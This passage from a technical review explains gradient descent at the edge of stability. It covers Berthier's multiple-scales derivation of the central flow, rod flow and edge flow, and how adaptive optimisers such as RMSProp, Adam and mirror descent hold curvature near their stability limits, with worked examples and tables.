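Berthier introduced such a limit in September 2026. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a valley with a level floor, h tilts the floor, and ε is a small number. Gradient descent with learning rate η on g + εh takes exactly the same steps as gradient descent with learning rate εη on g/ε + h. In the second form, a smaller ε makes the walls steeper and the learning rate proportionally smaller, so the product of steepness and learning rate doesn't change. To keep the algebra simple, Berthier assumes that the floor is straight and that the walls curve upwards in every direction across it.

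The main example has two weights, with

g = ½(y + ζx)x² and h = −x − y

The number ζ makes the valley lopsided. With ζ = 0 and without the −x, this is the two-weight valley of the first section with a gentler slope along the floor. One step of gradient descent gives

x → x − η(yx + 3ζx²/2 − ε)

y → y + η(ε − x²/2)

On average, y stops rising when x² is 2ε, so the bounces are of order √ε. y differs from 2/η by an amount that is also of order √ε, which makes the bounce grow or shrink by a fraction of that order at each step. One self-stabilisation cycle therefore takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, while moving a fixed distance along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. The table shows how these times separate at η = 0.3.

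| ε | Size of the balanced bounce | Steps for one small turn of the cycle | Steps for y to rise by 1 on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.14 | 150 | 330 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | 1,500 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0014 | 15,000 | 3.3 million |

If k counts the steps, the sign of x changes on the timescale k, the cycle turns on the timescale ε^½k, and the centre drifts on the timescale εk. At ε = 10⁻², the cycle completes only about two turns in the time y would take to rise by 1. At ε = 10⁻⁶, it completes more than two hundred, so the centre hardly moves during each turn and averaging over whole turns becomes accurate.

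Berthier turns this into a derivation with the method of multiple scales, a standard tool of perturbation theory. It treats the three timescales as independent variables, t₁, t₂ and t₃, and expands the weights in powers of √ε:

x = x₀ + √ε x₁ + εx₂ + …, and y likewise.

Matching terms of the same size in the update rules gives an equation for each correction. Each correction must stay bounded, because one that grew without limit would eventually exceed the terms before it.

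The leading term x₀ is zero, because the path stays near the floor. At order √ε, each step multiplies x₁ by 1 − ηy₀. Below the stability limit x₁ dies out, and at the limit it flips sign at each step with a size a. At order ε, the next correction, x₂, also flips sign at each step. Any leftover term that flips in time with it would make it grow for ever, like regular pushes on a swing. The leftover term vanishes only if

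da/dt₂ = ηay₁

The same reasoning for y gives

dy₁/dt₂ = η(1 − a²/2)

These are the self-stabilisation equations, which here come out of the expansion. The leading term y₀ rises steadily to 2/η and stays there.

For a general valley with one steep direction, the leading term follows

dy₀/dt₃ = −η[∇h + ½σ²∇S]

where S is the sharpness of g on the floor, and σ² is zero unless S equals 2/η. This is the central flow: the gradient flow of h confined to the stable part of the valley, with σ² as the multiplier. Because a measures the bounce in units of √ε, the actual oscillation variance is εσ². In the two-weight example, runs with ε between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ moved closer to this flow as ε fell.

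Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. Berthier doesn't bound the terms the method leaves out or prove that gradient descent converges to the flow. Berthier also assumes that the limiting path exists and, as Cohen and colleagues did, that the sharpness along it stays at or below 2/η.

### When nothing starts the bounce

The −x in h is there to keep the cap from failing. Without it, each step multiplies a small x by 1 − ηy, and x shrinks to almost nothing during the approach to the limit, which takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Once y passes the limit, the bounce needs a similarly long time to recover.

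With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.03, the limit is 6.67. If y starts at 5 and x starts small, x shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁵ by the time y reaches the limit. Then x doesn't regain its starting size until y is about 8.7, where each bounce is 60% larger than the last. In Berthier's run with these values of η and ε, and with ζ = 1, the delayed push was so strong that the weights diverged.

With the −x term, the lowest point across the valley is at x = ε/y instead of zero. This point moves as y rises, and the weights lag behind it by a few millionths in the example. That lag is far larger than 10⁻²⁵ and is enough to start the bounce soon after y crosses the limit. Berthier conjectures that the central flow always needs some sideways disturbance, which could come from a tilt across the valley, noise or rounding errors.

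### What damps the cycle

The predator–prey equations for the cycle have closed loops, but in real networks the swings usually shrink when one eigenvalue is at the edge. Berthier explains how this can happen by carrying the expansion one order further, to ε^(3/2). Berthier measures the size of a loop by its energy, which is the conserved quantity of those equations in another form:

E = y₁²/2 + a²/4 − ½ ln a²

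Over the slow timescale, this energy changes at the rate

dE/dt₃ = η²(2 − 9ζ²) × (average of y₁² over one turn)

The 2 comes from the discrete steps, which slightly widen each loop. The −9ζ² comes from the lopsided walls. A bounce of size a in x shifts its centre towards the less curved side by ¾ηζa², which lowers the curvature at the centre by (9/4)ηζ²a². A large bounce therefore grows more slowly than it would from the excess curvature alone, even before y falls, and this damps the cycle. Walls that flatten with height would have a similar effect, because they also lower the average curvature across a large bounce.

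The loops shrink if ζ² exceeds 2/9, which means ζ is above about 0.47 or below about −0.47. With ζ = 1 and η = 0.3, a small loop loses about 60% of its excess energy per turn at ε = 10⁻², but only about 9% at ε = 10⁻⁴. If ζ² is below 2/9, the loops grow until the bounces are too large for the expansion to be accurate. In Berthier's runs the energy then levelled off at a high value, which the theory doesn't predict.

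It is an open question why neural networks have sharp valleys, and why those valleys should be of the damping kind. Several observations do fit the idea that sharp valleys exist. The Hessian has a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest, and successive gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Most of the gradient lies along the steepest directions, yet moving along them contributes almost nothing to the long-term fall in the loss.

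### Several steep directions

With several eigenvalues at the edge, the size a becomes a vector and the excess curvature becomes a matrix, U. For the valley with two steep directions and three weights along the floor from the first section, Berthier's equations reduce to

da/dt₂ = ηUa

dU/dt₂ = η(G − ½aaᵀ)

where aaᵀ is the matrix with entries aᵢaⱼ. The matrix G holds the rates at which the tilt of the floor would raise the entries of the Hessian. Damian and colleagues had left this case open.

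If U stays bounded, the average of aaᵀ must be 2G, which is the covariance Σ that the central flow computes. A steady bounce generally can't have this covariance, so the equations have no resting point towards which friction could shrink the cycle. The motion isn't necessarily periodic, so Berthier has to assume that its long-run average exists.

The expansion also explains why the loss curve stays spiky. To leading order, the loss at the edge is

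min g + ε(h + ‖a‖²/η)

with h evaluated on the floor. The progress along the floor and the extra loss from bouncing are both of order ε, so the spikes don't become small compared with the progress as ε shrinks.

### Oscillation through complex numbers

To reproduce the overshoot and the loss spikes that the central flow averages away, a model has to contain the bouncing in some form.

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, let the weights take complex values. Gradient flow moves against each component of the gradient along the Hessian's eigenvectors. Their principal flow multiplies each component by

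ln(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ)

instead of −1, where λ is the eigenvalue. At ηλ = 2, the logarithm is ln(−1) = iπ, so a weight on a parabola follows e^(iπt)x. It goes round the minimum in a half-circle through the complex numbers, reaches −x after one step and is back at x after two.

The principal flow is exact on any quadratic, but it drops the terms with third and higher derivatives, including those that push gradient descent towards lower curvature. On the banana function, a curved test valley, with the curvature far above the stability limit, it failed to follow gradient descent until Rosca and colleagues added one third-derivative term. On a small network, it was more accurate over a few steps than the gradient flow and the flow with the gradient-norm penalty. Above the stability limit, its errors built up over longer runs, probably because its weights acquired imaginary parts, which gradient descent's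 weights don't have. It also requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at each step, which takes far too much computation for a large network.

### Rod flow

The models of 2026 keep the weights real and leave out the sign flips. They describe two successive positions by their midpoint and by half the displacement between them:

c = (w_t + w_{t+1})/2 and δ = (w_{t+1} − w_t)/2

*Rod Flow*, from February 2026, pictures these positions as the two ends of a rod. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients at c + δ and c − δ. Gradient descent then gives, with no approximation,

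c → c − ½η(g₊ + g₋)

δδᵀ → ¼η²(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − δδᵀ

When the weights bounce, δ changes sign at every step, but δδᵀ keeps its sign and can change smoothly. Regis and Chewi therefore turned the two rules into differential equations for the midpoint and for a matrix Σ that represents δδᵀ. They recover δ from the largest eigenvalue of Σ and its eigenvector.

On a parabola, Σ grows exactly when the curvature is above 2/η. On the loss ½x² − ¼x⁴ with η = 2.1, Σ settles at 1 − 2/η = 0.048, which gives a half-distance of 0.218, the exact size of the two-step orbit. The central flow makes no prediction there because the curvature at the centre is above 2/η. Rod flow needs only gradients and Hessian-vector products, so it avoids the complementarity problem that the central flow solves at every moment.

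The network tests in *Rod Flow* began after the oscillations had become regular. Marion started earlier and found a serious fault in rod flow. In a small fully connected network with η = 0.017, the sharpness levelled off around the limit under gradient descent but kept rising far beyond it under rod flow, as it did under plain gradient flow.

The fault comes from what the half-distance contains. Before the bouncing starts, successive positions differ mainly because the weights are moving downhill, so the rod lies along the valley. The squared half-distance, x², then obeys roughly

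dx²/dt = ½η²‖∇L‖² − 2x²

with one unit of time per step. The term that lengthens the rod doesn't depend on the size of the bounce. Crossing the stability limit therefore doesn't set off exponential growth.

In the two-weight valley of the first section, for example, each step along the floor with η = 0.1 raises y by 0.05, so the rod has a half-length of 0.025 along y. A much smaller sideways bounce doesn't affect the leading eigenvector of Σ. Rod flow evaluates the gradient only at the two ends of the rod, which both lie on the floor, where the sideways slope is zero. The sideways part of Σ then decays even when y is above 20.

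### Edge flow

Marion's own model, edge flow, tracks the direction and the size of the bounce separately. Besides the centre c, it has a unit vector u and a size x. With one unit of time per step, its equations are

dc/dt = −½η[∇L(c + xu) + ∇L(c − xu)]

du/dt = 2η[Hu − (uᵀHu)u]

dx/dt = (ηS − 2)x

The first equation moves the centre against the average of the gradients at the two ends of the bounce, as in rod flow. The second turns u towards the steepest direction without changing its length. The third makes the bounce grow when the sharpness at the centre is above 2/η and shrink when it is below. None of the equations fixes the sharpness at this limit, but self-stabilisation keeps it there.

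In this model too, the bounce would shrink to almost nothing before the sharpness reached the limit. Marion therefore sets a minimum for x, which plays the same role as the −x in Berthier's example.

To simulate edge flow, Marion replaces the second equation with a simple rule that multiplies u by the Hessian and rescales the result to length one. The length before rescaling estimates the sharpness, so the sharpness needs no separate computation. One update needs two gradients and one Hessian–vector product, about three times the computation of a gradient descent step. The main experiments used eight updates per step, or about 24 times the computation. This is still far less than finding the central flow's covariance requires when many directions are steep.

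Marion tested a convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet and a vision transformer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with squared error and with cross-entropy. Edge flow tracked the loss and the sharpness in all six runs. It reproduced the overshoot and the shrinking swings after the sharpness reached the limit, and with cross-entropy it left the edge when gradient descent did. In the one run that included both flows, edge flow's weights were only slightly closer to gradient descent's than the central flow's were, and the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent.

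The timing of edge flow's swings was less reliable. It depended on the minimum bounce and the number of updates per step, and matched best with a small minimum and a single update. Marion argues that these timing errors matter little for the long-term path and leaves a rigorous bound on the error to future work.

The model also suggested ways to reduce the loss spike at the start of the edge of stability. Marion raised the minimum bounce from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ in a small fully connected network with η = 0.02. This reduced both the sharpness overshoot and the loss spike without changing the later part of the run. The result fits the predator–prey equations, in which a larger starting bounce produces a smaller loop.

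Using more updates per step also suppressed the spike, because the centre then follows the sudden turn towards lower curvature more accurately. At η = 0.4, gradient descent and edge flow with one update per step both diverged within a few steps. Edge flow with four updates kept training at that step size, but diverged at about η = 0.5. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the steepest direction might stabilise large training runs, but tested these ideas only on the small network.

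### The corrected rod flow

In November 2026, Regis and Chewi accepted Marion's criticism and traced the fault to the assumption that δδᵀ changes smoothly. Let ḡ be the average of the gradients at the two ends of the rod and ĝ half their difference. Up to a choice of sign, the half-distance at step t is approximately

½η(ḡ + (−1)ᵗĝ)

The first part is the steady downhill motion and the second is the oscillation. Multiplying this vector by itself produces cross terms that flip sign at every step. These terms are negligible when one part is much larger than the other, as in the regular oscillations of the first tests, but they matter when the two parts have similar sizes, which happens just as self-stabilisation begins.

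The corrected model tracks only the bouncing part:

dc/dt = −ηḡ

dδ/dt = ηĝ − 2δ

For a small bounce, ĝ is about Hδ, so the second equation becomes dδ/dt = (ηH − 2I)δ, where I is the identity matrix. Each component of the bounce grows exponentially when its curvature is above 2/η, as in edge flow. In the two-weight valley, the part of δ along y decays to zero, and a small sideways part grows once y passes 20.

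The timing of this growth depends on the computer's numerical precision. In theory, gradient descent's sideways motion should keep shrinking until the sharpness reaches the limit. In Regis and Chewi's runs, it stopped shrinking at a small value because rounding the stored weights to 32-bit numbers disturbed them by about 10⁻⁸ at each step. The corrected rod flow started oscillating too late until Regis and Chewi gave δ a minimum size to imitate this rounding.

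They derive both this model and the central flow from the edge coupling, the function whose critical points are the fixed points and two-step orbits of gradient descent. For rod flow, the midpoint moves downhill on this function while δ moves uphill. For the central flow, they replace the loss around the midpoint with its quadratic approximation, which leaves

L(c) + ½⟨H − (2/η)I, Σ⟩

and choose the covariance Σ that makes this as large as possible. If every curvature is below 2/η, the best choice is Σ = 0. If one is above, there is no largest value. At the limit, any Σ confined to the directions at the edge does equally well, and the requirement that the path stay within the limit from then on picks out one. This reproduces the central flow's conditions from a single rule, though it doesn't prove that gradient descent obeys the rule.

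### One bounce, averaged over different times

Regis and Chewi use Berthier's timescales to explain why rod flow describes the bounce with a single vector while the central flow needs a matrix. Rod flow averages only over the sign flips, so it still contains the self-stabilisation cycle, which the central flow also averages over. With two steep directions, the rod turns back and forth between them, and the matrix Σ is the average over those turns.

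The corrected equations show what makes the rod turn. If the curvatures in the two directions are λ₁ and λ₂, and θ is the rod's angle from the first direction, then

dθ/dt = −½η(λ₁ − λ₂) sin 2θ

The rod turns towards the direction with the higher curvature. Bouncing along that direction lowers its curvature, and once the other direction has the higher curvature, the rod turns back.

Regis and Chewi tested this on a fully connected network with two eigenvalues at the edge. They averaged rod flow's δδᵀ over longer and longer windows and compared the result with Σ. The participation ratio, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), is 1 for motion along one line and 2 for equal motion in two directions. It rose from 1 for a single step to 1.67 for 250 steps, compared with 1.70 for the central flow. The distance between the two matrices, scaled by the size of the oscillations, fell from 0.69 to 0.06. Averaging over roughly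 two turns of the cycle was enough for the matrices to agree closely.

It is less clear whether the extra detail improves accuracy. Berthier judged in September that models which keep the cycle bring only minor improvements, because the cycles they predict often have the wrong size or timing. That comparison included the original rod flow and the mean–fluctuation model from Chodron de Courcel's *Gradient descent at the Edge of Stability* (2026). The mean–fluctuation model couples the average path to the covariance of the oscillations through an effective free energy, which is the loss plus a term that depends on curvature.

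Regis and Chewi repeated the comparison with their corrected model, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. They started the flows 500 to 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached the limit, so the test included the onset that their first experiments had skipped. Rod flow, edge flow, the central flow and the mean–fluctuation model all stayed more than ten times closer than gradient flow to the centre of gradient descent's oscillations. On a fully connected network and a CNN, rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best model. On a vision transformer, the four models' distances from the centre were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was closest by a small margin.

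In a longer run on the fully connected network, the error of both rod flow and the central flow rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit, then roughly doubled when a third did. Both were still more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was.

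## Adaptive methods, momentum and mirror descent

Most people who train large networks use Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam averages recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. The averaging argument for why oscillation lowers curvature should still apply, because it requires only that the weights oscillate. But an algorithm that adjusts its own steps can also stop an oscillation from growing by making those steps smaller, and then the curvature may not have to fall at all.

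### Stability when each weight has its own step

Methods of this kind multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix P, the preconditioner:

w → w − ηP⁻¹∇L(w)

The preconditioner P is usually diagonal, with one positive entry Pᵢ per weight, so weight i has an effective step size of η/Pᵢ. In the rescaled coordinates P^½w, the update is plain gradient descent with learning rate η, and the Hessian becomes P^(−½)HP^(−½), whose largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. If P is fixed and the loss is quadratic, oscillations grow once the preconditioned sharpness exceeds 2/η. For example, if two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1 and the entries of P are 10 and 0.5, the preconditioned curvatures are 10 and 2. The largest stable η is then 0.2, compared with 0.02 without preconditioning.

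RMSProp builds P from a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient:

ν → β₂ν + (1 − β₂)(∇L)², with P = √ν

Adam also replaces the gradient in the step by a running average of its own:

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)∇L

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

This momentum raises the stability limit. Suppose that a weight on a parabola of curvature S jumps between x and −x. Then m also flips sign at every step, which is possible only if its size is (1 − β₁)S|x|/(1 + β₁). Each step has to cover a distance of 2|x|, so the limit is

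S = 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁))

At β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η. The limit given earlier for full-batch momentum, 2(1 + β)/η, is lower because that version adds the whole gradient to m, not a tenth of it. For Adam, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness.

Cohen et al. (2022) found that full-batch Adam trains near this limit. According to Fong and Yang's *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the preconditioned sharpness in that study rose to the limit and then stayed near it. Cohen et al. also saw RMSProp oscillate around its own limit of 2/η.

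### A step size that the bouncing sets

Scalar RMSProp is a simpler method that uses one effective step size, η/√ν, for all the weights, where ν is a running average of ‖∇L‖². On the parabola ½·5x² with η = 0.1, plain gradient descent would settle at the bottom, but scalar RMSProp can jump between x = 0.05 and x = −0.05 forever. The slope at those points is ±0.25, so √ν is 0.25 and the effective step size is 0.4, which is exactly the stability limit of 2/5 for a curvature of 5. If the jumps shrink, ν falls and the effective step size grows until the motion is unstable again.

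Fong and Yang proved that RMSProp behaves this way on any quadratic that curves in a single direction, as long as its steps can grow large enough to reach the limit. The preconditioned sharpness can't stay below the limit by a fixed margin forever, or above it by one. Their result for Adam is weaker. At the common settings, they proved that the preconditioned sharpness can't stay below about 99.5% of the limit forever. But from some starting states, momentum lets the oscillation shrink while the preconditioned sharpness remains above the limit.

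When the sharpness stops rising at 2/η under plain gradient descent, this is a sign that something is holding the curvature down. But an adaptive method can hover at its stability limit just by adjusting its step size, as it can on a quadratic, whose curvature never changes.

On a neural network, both effects occur. *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows* (Damian, 2026) describes the cycle for RMSProp. While training is stable, progressive sharpening raises the curvature, and small gradients let ν shrink, which lengthens the steps. Higher curvature and longer steps both raise the preconditioned sharpness until the weights start to oscillate. The oscillation then lowers the curvature, and the large gradients on the valley's walls raise ν, which shortens the steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) points out that the growth in ν offsets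 some of the excess sharpness, so the oscillation doesn't have to grow as large.

Cohen and colleagues separated the two effects by deriving a central flow for scalar RMSProp. When the weights oscillate in one direction with variance σ², the average of ‖∇L‖² is about ‖∇L‖² + S²σ², with the gradient and S taken at the centre. The oscillation therefore enters the equation for ν as well as the equation for the weights. Requiring the preconditioned sharpness to stay at 2/η fixes the effective step at 2/S and gives

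dw/dt = −(2/S)[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

σ² = [β₂α + (1 − β₂)(S²/4 − ‖∇L‖²/η²)] / [½β₂‖∇S‖² + (1 − β₂)S²/η²]

where α is again −∇L·∇S. The step of 2/S is the longest that would be stable for plain gradient descent at the same weights. Scalar RMSProp finds it without ever computing the sharpness.

With β₂ = 1, ν never changes, and the variance σ² is 2α/‖∇S‖², as for gradient descent. With β₂ = 0, the method is normalised gradient descent, and σ² is close to η²/4. The resulting drift is −(η²/4)∇ln S per step, which matches the result Arora, Li and Panigrahi proved in 2022.

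The learning rate η no longer affects the step size directly, only the strength of the penalty. The table shows the formula's results for the two-weight valley at a curvature of 20, with β₂ = 0.99.

| Learning rate η | Effective step | Variance σ² | Change in curvature per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | +0.033 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.01 | −0.050 |

All three runs are at the edge of stability, but the curvature rises in the first and falls in the third. The limit applies to the product of the curvature and the effective step size, so the curvature itself has no fixed limit.

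### Switching off the curvature term

To find out how much the penalty matters, Cohen and colleagues removed it from the flow and kept the step of 2/S:

dw/dt = −(2/S)∇L

They compared this with the full flow, and with scalar RMSProp itself, on a Mamba network learning to sort lists. They used two learning rates and started every run from the same weights. At first, the flow without the penalty lowered the loss fastest, and the flow with the strongest penalty lowered it most slowly. Later the order reversed. Without the penalty, the weights had moved into sharper regions, where 2/S is small, and progress had slowed.

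The order can reverse in the three-weight valley, L = ½yx² − ½y − v. Both flows start on the floor at y = 20, with η = 2 and β₂ = 0.99. With the penalty, y stays at almost exactly 20 and the step at 0.1, while without it y climbs and the step shrinks.

| Steps taken | Fall in floor loss with the penalty | Fall without it | Step size without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 11.2 | 0.082 |
| 250 | 25 | 25 | 0.067 |
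| 1,000 | 100 | 72.5 | 0.041 |

Without the penalty, the weights can reduce the loss by moving along y as well as v, which puts them ahead early in the run. But the movement along y narrows the valley and shortens their steps for the rest of the run.

Plain gradient descent gets no such benefit, because its step size stays at η however flat the valley becomes. The curvature term keeps it stable but only slows the decrease in loss, so in the same valley its central flow never catches up with gradient flow.

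Cohen and colleagues call the benefit for adaptive methods "acceleration via regularization". A larger η can also speed up scalar RMSProp in this way, even though it doesn't directly lengthen the steps. It strengthens the curvature penalty, which steers the weights to flatter regions, where the steps can be longer. Regis and Chewi use the same phrase to describe how a growing ν lets training tolerate more sharpness. The ablation suggests that the benefit comes from the curvature penalty instead, because both flows adapt their steps in the same way and only one has the penalty.

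The evidence comes from comparing flows. RMSProp has no separate penalty to delete, so the conclusion depends on how closely the full flow follows RMSProp. In the sorting experiment, it followed scalar RMSProp closely at both learning rates.

### One step size per weight

Ordinary RMSProp keeps a separate ν for every weight, and many combinations of step sizes are stable at the same point. The combination it uses depends on its past gradients, so the central flow has to track ν alongside the weights. Cohen and colleagues found that after some time at the edge of stability, ν usually settles at values that depend only on the current weights. If sᵢ is the effective step for weight i and gᵢ is its gradient at the centre of the oscillation, the settled steps minimise

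Σᵢ 1/sᵢ + (1/η²) Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ²

among all the steps that keep training stable.

The first sum favours long steps, especially for weights whose steps would otherwise be very short. If the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and 5 in both off-diagonal entries, minimising the first sum alone gives steps of about 0.019 and 0.33. Plain gradient descent could use a step of at most 0.02 for both weights. RMSProp thus adapts to the Hessian while computing only gradients, because the oscillations make ν depend on the curvature.

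The second sum is less helpful because Σsᵢgᵢ² is the rate at which a smooth flow with those steps would lower the loss, so making it small slows training. Cohen and colleagues confirmed that the steps from the first sum alone would lower the loss faster at the same weights. RMSProp's actual steps were usually better than the best single step shared by all weights, but not always, particularly when η was small. Raising η reduces the influence of the second sum.

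The penalty carries over too. For large η and small β₂, the flow is approximately

dwᵢ/dt = −sᵢ ∂/∂wᵢ [L + (η²/4) Σⱼ 1/sⱼ]

with the steps that minimise the first sum alone. RMSProp then takes the longest steps it can, in the sense of that sum, and also moves to places where they can be longer still.

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet on a subset of CIFAR-10 with squared error, η = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and β₂ = 0.99. As in the scalar case, when they switched off the curvature term in the flow, the weights moved into increasingly sharp regions, the steps became shorter and the loss fell more slowly. The full flow stayed close to RMSProp, though the flows for RMSProp were generally somewhat less accurate than those for gradient descent.

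Curvature can still rise during training even when the penalty keeps it lower than it would otherwise be. In a run that Regis and Chewi show, the ordinary sharpness kept climbing under RMSProp while the preconditioned sharpness stayed around 2/η. A network trained with an adaptive method therefore needn't be flat by the usual measure, even if the oscillations acted to reduce its curvature throughout training.

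### Momentum and Adam

Momentum oscillates too, with m flipping sign along with the weights. In their rod-flow model for Adam, Regis and Chewi therefore made the two ends of the rod successive pairs of weights and momentum. They let ν evolve smoothly, because squaring the gradient removes its sign. The model tracked eight optimisers better than the corresponding smooth flows. But like the first rod flow for gradient descent, it had to start after the oscillations had become regular. On a fully connected network, it worked only for β₁ up to 0.8.

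In November 2026, Regis and Chewi corrected these faults and derived central flows for momentum and Adam. They built on an edge coupling for momentum from Regis (2026), in *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability*. For gradient descent with momentum, also known as the heavy-ball method, the central flow is

dw/dt = −η[β₁m + (1 − β₁)G]

dm/dt = (1 − β₁)(G − m)

with G = ∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩. Momentum averages the gradient over time, and the curvature term is part of what it averages. In the flow for Adam, √ν divides each weight's step, and the oscillations also feed into ν.

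In the two-weight valley with η = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 380. When the weights reach it, m still contains the downhill slope from earlier steps, so the flow needs a variance of 10 to stop y from rising. Within a few steps m adjusts, and the variance settles at 1, the same value as without momentum.

Plain gradient descent would need a learning rate nineteen times smaller to have the same limit on curvature. Its two-step orbits would then be identical to those of the heavy-ball method, but it would move nineteen times more slowly along the valley floor. Momentum therefore raises the limit on curvature for a given speed, but oscillation still enforces that limit.

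Momentum also changes how oscillations die out. At β₁ = 0.9, a curvature less than 0.1% below the limit is enough to make the weights w and the momentum m spiral inwards, shrinking their swings by about 5% per step. With plain gradient descent at the same relative distance from its limit, the swings would shrink by less than 0.2% per step. The ratio between the swings in m and those in w fluctuates during these spirals, but its time average matches the theory's prediction.

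Regis and Chewi tested the flows on the same three networks as their corrected rod flow for gradient descent, again starting before the oscillations began. For Adam they used β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and the usual correction for starting the running averages at zero. The preconditioned sharpness settled at 38/η in all three networks, and under Adam itself it fluctuated within a few per cent of that value. Rod flow and the central flow stayed closer to Adam's path than the smooth flow did. The same was true for AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights towards zero at each step, on a fully connected network.

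These tests support the flow as a whole more than they support the curvature penalty. The smooth flow leaves out both the penalty and the oscillations' contribution to ν, so we can't tell from its failure how much each one matters. The ablation on RMSProp does isolate the penalty, but RMSProp has no momentum.

### The curvature along the actual step

The preconditioned sharpness doesn't always settle where the theory puts it. Fong and Yang trained a ResNet with batch normalisation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With β₁ = 0, the preconditioned sharpness stayed well above its limit. They therefore measured the active curvature, the preconditioned curvature along the optimiser's current gradient direction:

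(gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g) / (gᵀP⁻¹g)

where g is the gradient. This stayed close to the limit for most of training, with and without momentum.

The largest eigenvalue and the active curvature can differ, as in the extreme case where a weight's gradient is exactly zero. The weight's ν then decays towards zero, so its effective step keeps growing and its preconditioned curvature can climb far past the limit. No oscillation starts, because the weight never moves. The largest eigenvalue includes this direction, but the active curvature excludes it.

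If the active curvature is near the limit, successive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang observed such reversals in several kinds of network, including GPT-2 medium, a language model much larger than the networks in the flow experiments. The oscillation that the averaging argument requires therefore also occurs at that scale, but the reversals don't show how the oscillation affects the curvature.

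*The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared thirteen optimisers by training a five-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full batches, using five learning rates for each optimiser. The table gives the sharpness, preconditioned where appropriate, as a multiple of the predicted limit. Each figure is a median over the part of training between the first and last times this multiple crossed 0.75.

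| Optimiser | Sharpness divided by predicted limit |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62, rising with the learning rate |
| Gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 |
| AdaGrad | up to 21.07 |

AdaGrad divides each step by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so a period of large gradients permanently shrinks its later steps. The excess curvature for plain gradient descent is harder to dismiss, since that method has no preconditioner or momentum to complicate the prediction. Part of the excess may come from measuring at the weights themselves, because the curvature rises away from the centre of the oscillation.

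Lee and Lee propose a different ratio. The slope alone predicts how much a step should lower the loss, and the curvature along the step reduces that drop. Their "realised edge" is this reduction divided by the predicted drop. Its median was at most about 1 for every optimiser, including AdaGrad. For plain gradient descent, it equals the average curvature along the step divided by 2/η, which is the quantity that Litman's formula tracks. But the ratio is close to 1 whenever the loss changes little compared with the predicted drop. A value near 1 is therefore good evidence that an optimiser is oscillating, but it doesn't say much about what limits the oscillation.

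Both results fit the averaging argument, because a steep direction that the optimiser hardly uses escapes the penalty and can stay steep.

### Mirror descent

In Adam and RMSProp, the preconditioner depends on past gradients. Mirror descent has a preconditioner that depends only on the current weights, which makes it easier to analyse. It uses a strictly convex function Φ, the potential. Each step converts the weights to z = ∇Φ(w), updates

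z → z − η∇L(w)

and converts z back to weights. With Φ = ½‖w‖², z equals w and the method is plain gradient descent. For other potentials, a short step changes the weights by about −ηG⁻¹∇L, where G is the Hessian of Φ at w.

Wang and Garg (2026), in *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability*, define the mirror sharpness as the largest value of uᵀHu among directions u with uᵀGu = 1, which is the preconditioned sharpness with P = G. They trained networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 with full batches and squared error. They tested a CNN with a potential that can be tuned from nearly Euclidean to strongly non-Euclidean, and a vision transformer with Φ = (1/p)Σ|wᵢ|ᵖ, for p = 1.5 and p = 3. In each case, across a range of learning rates, the mirror sharpness rose and then settled just above 2/η. The ordinary sharpness didn't settle there, and in the most strongly non-Euclidean case it kept drifting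 after the mirror sharpness had levelled off.

The usual explanation doesn't fully carry over. For gradient descent, the push from bouncing along u is ½σ²∇³L[u, u], and self-stabilisation works because ∇³L[u, u] is also the gradient of the sharpness. Wang and Garg found that the gradient of the mirror sharpness has an additional third-order term, because G changes as the weights move. Writing S_Φ for the mirror sharpness, differentiation gives

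∇S_Φ = ∇³L[u, u] − S_Φ∇³Φ[u, u]

The push no longer has to point along this gradient, so it need not lower the mirror sharpness.

A small valley shows how it can do the opposite. Take the loss ½yx² with the potential ½y²(1 + x²), which is convex near the floor for positive y. Across the floor, the loss has curvature y and the potential has curvature y², so the mirror sharpness is 1/y. With η = 1 the limit is 2, which the weights reach at y = 0.5. Starting there with x = 0.1, mirror descent gives:

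| Step | x | Curvature of the loss, y | Mirror sharpness on the floor, 1/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 1 | −0.102 | 0.495 | 2.021 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.489 | 2.044 |
| 3 | −0.114 | 0.483 | 2.071 |

The bouncing lowers the curvature of the loss, as in gradient descent. But the potential's curvature falls faster, which lengthens the effective step. The mirror sharpness therefore rises and the bounce grows, so the feedback that stabilises gradient descent is destabilising here.

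This needs a non-quadratic loss. Wang and Garg proved that on a quadratic loss, mirror descent is exactly gradient descent on a different loss in other coordinates, and that the mirror sharpness is the ordinary sharpness of that loss. The original argument then applies in the new coordinates.

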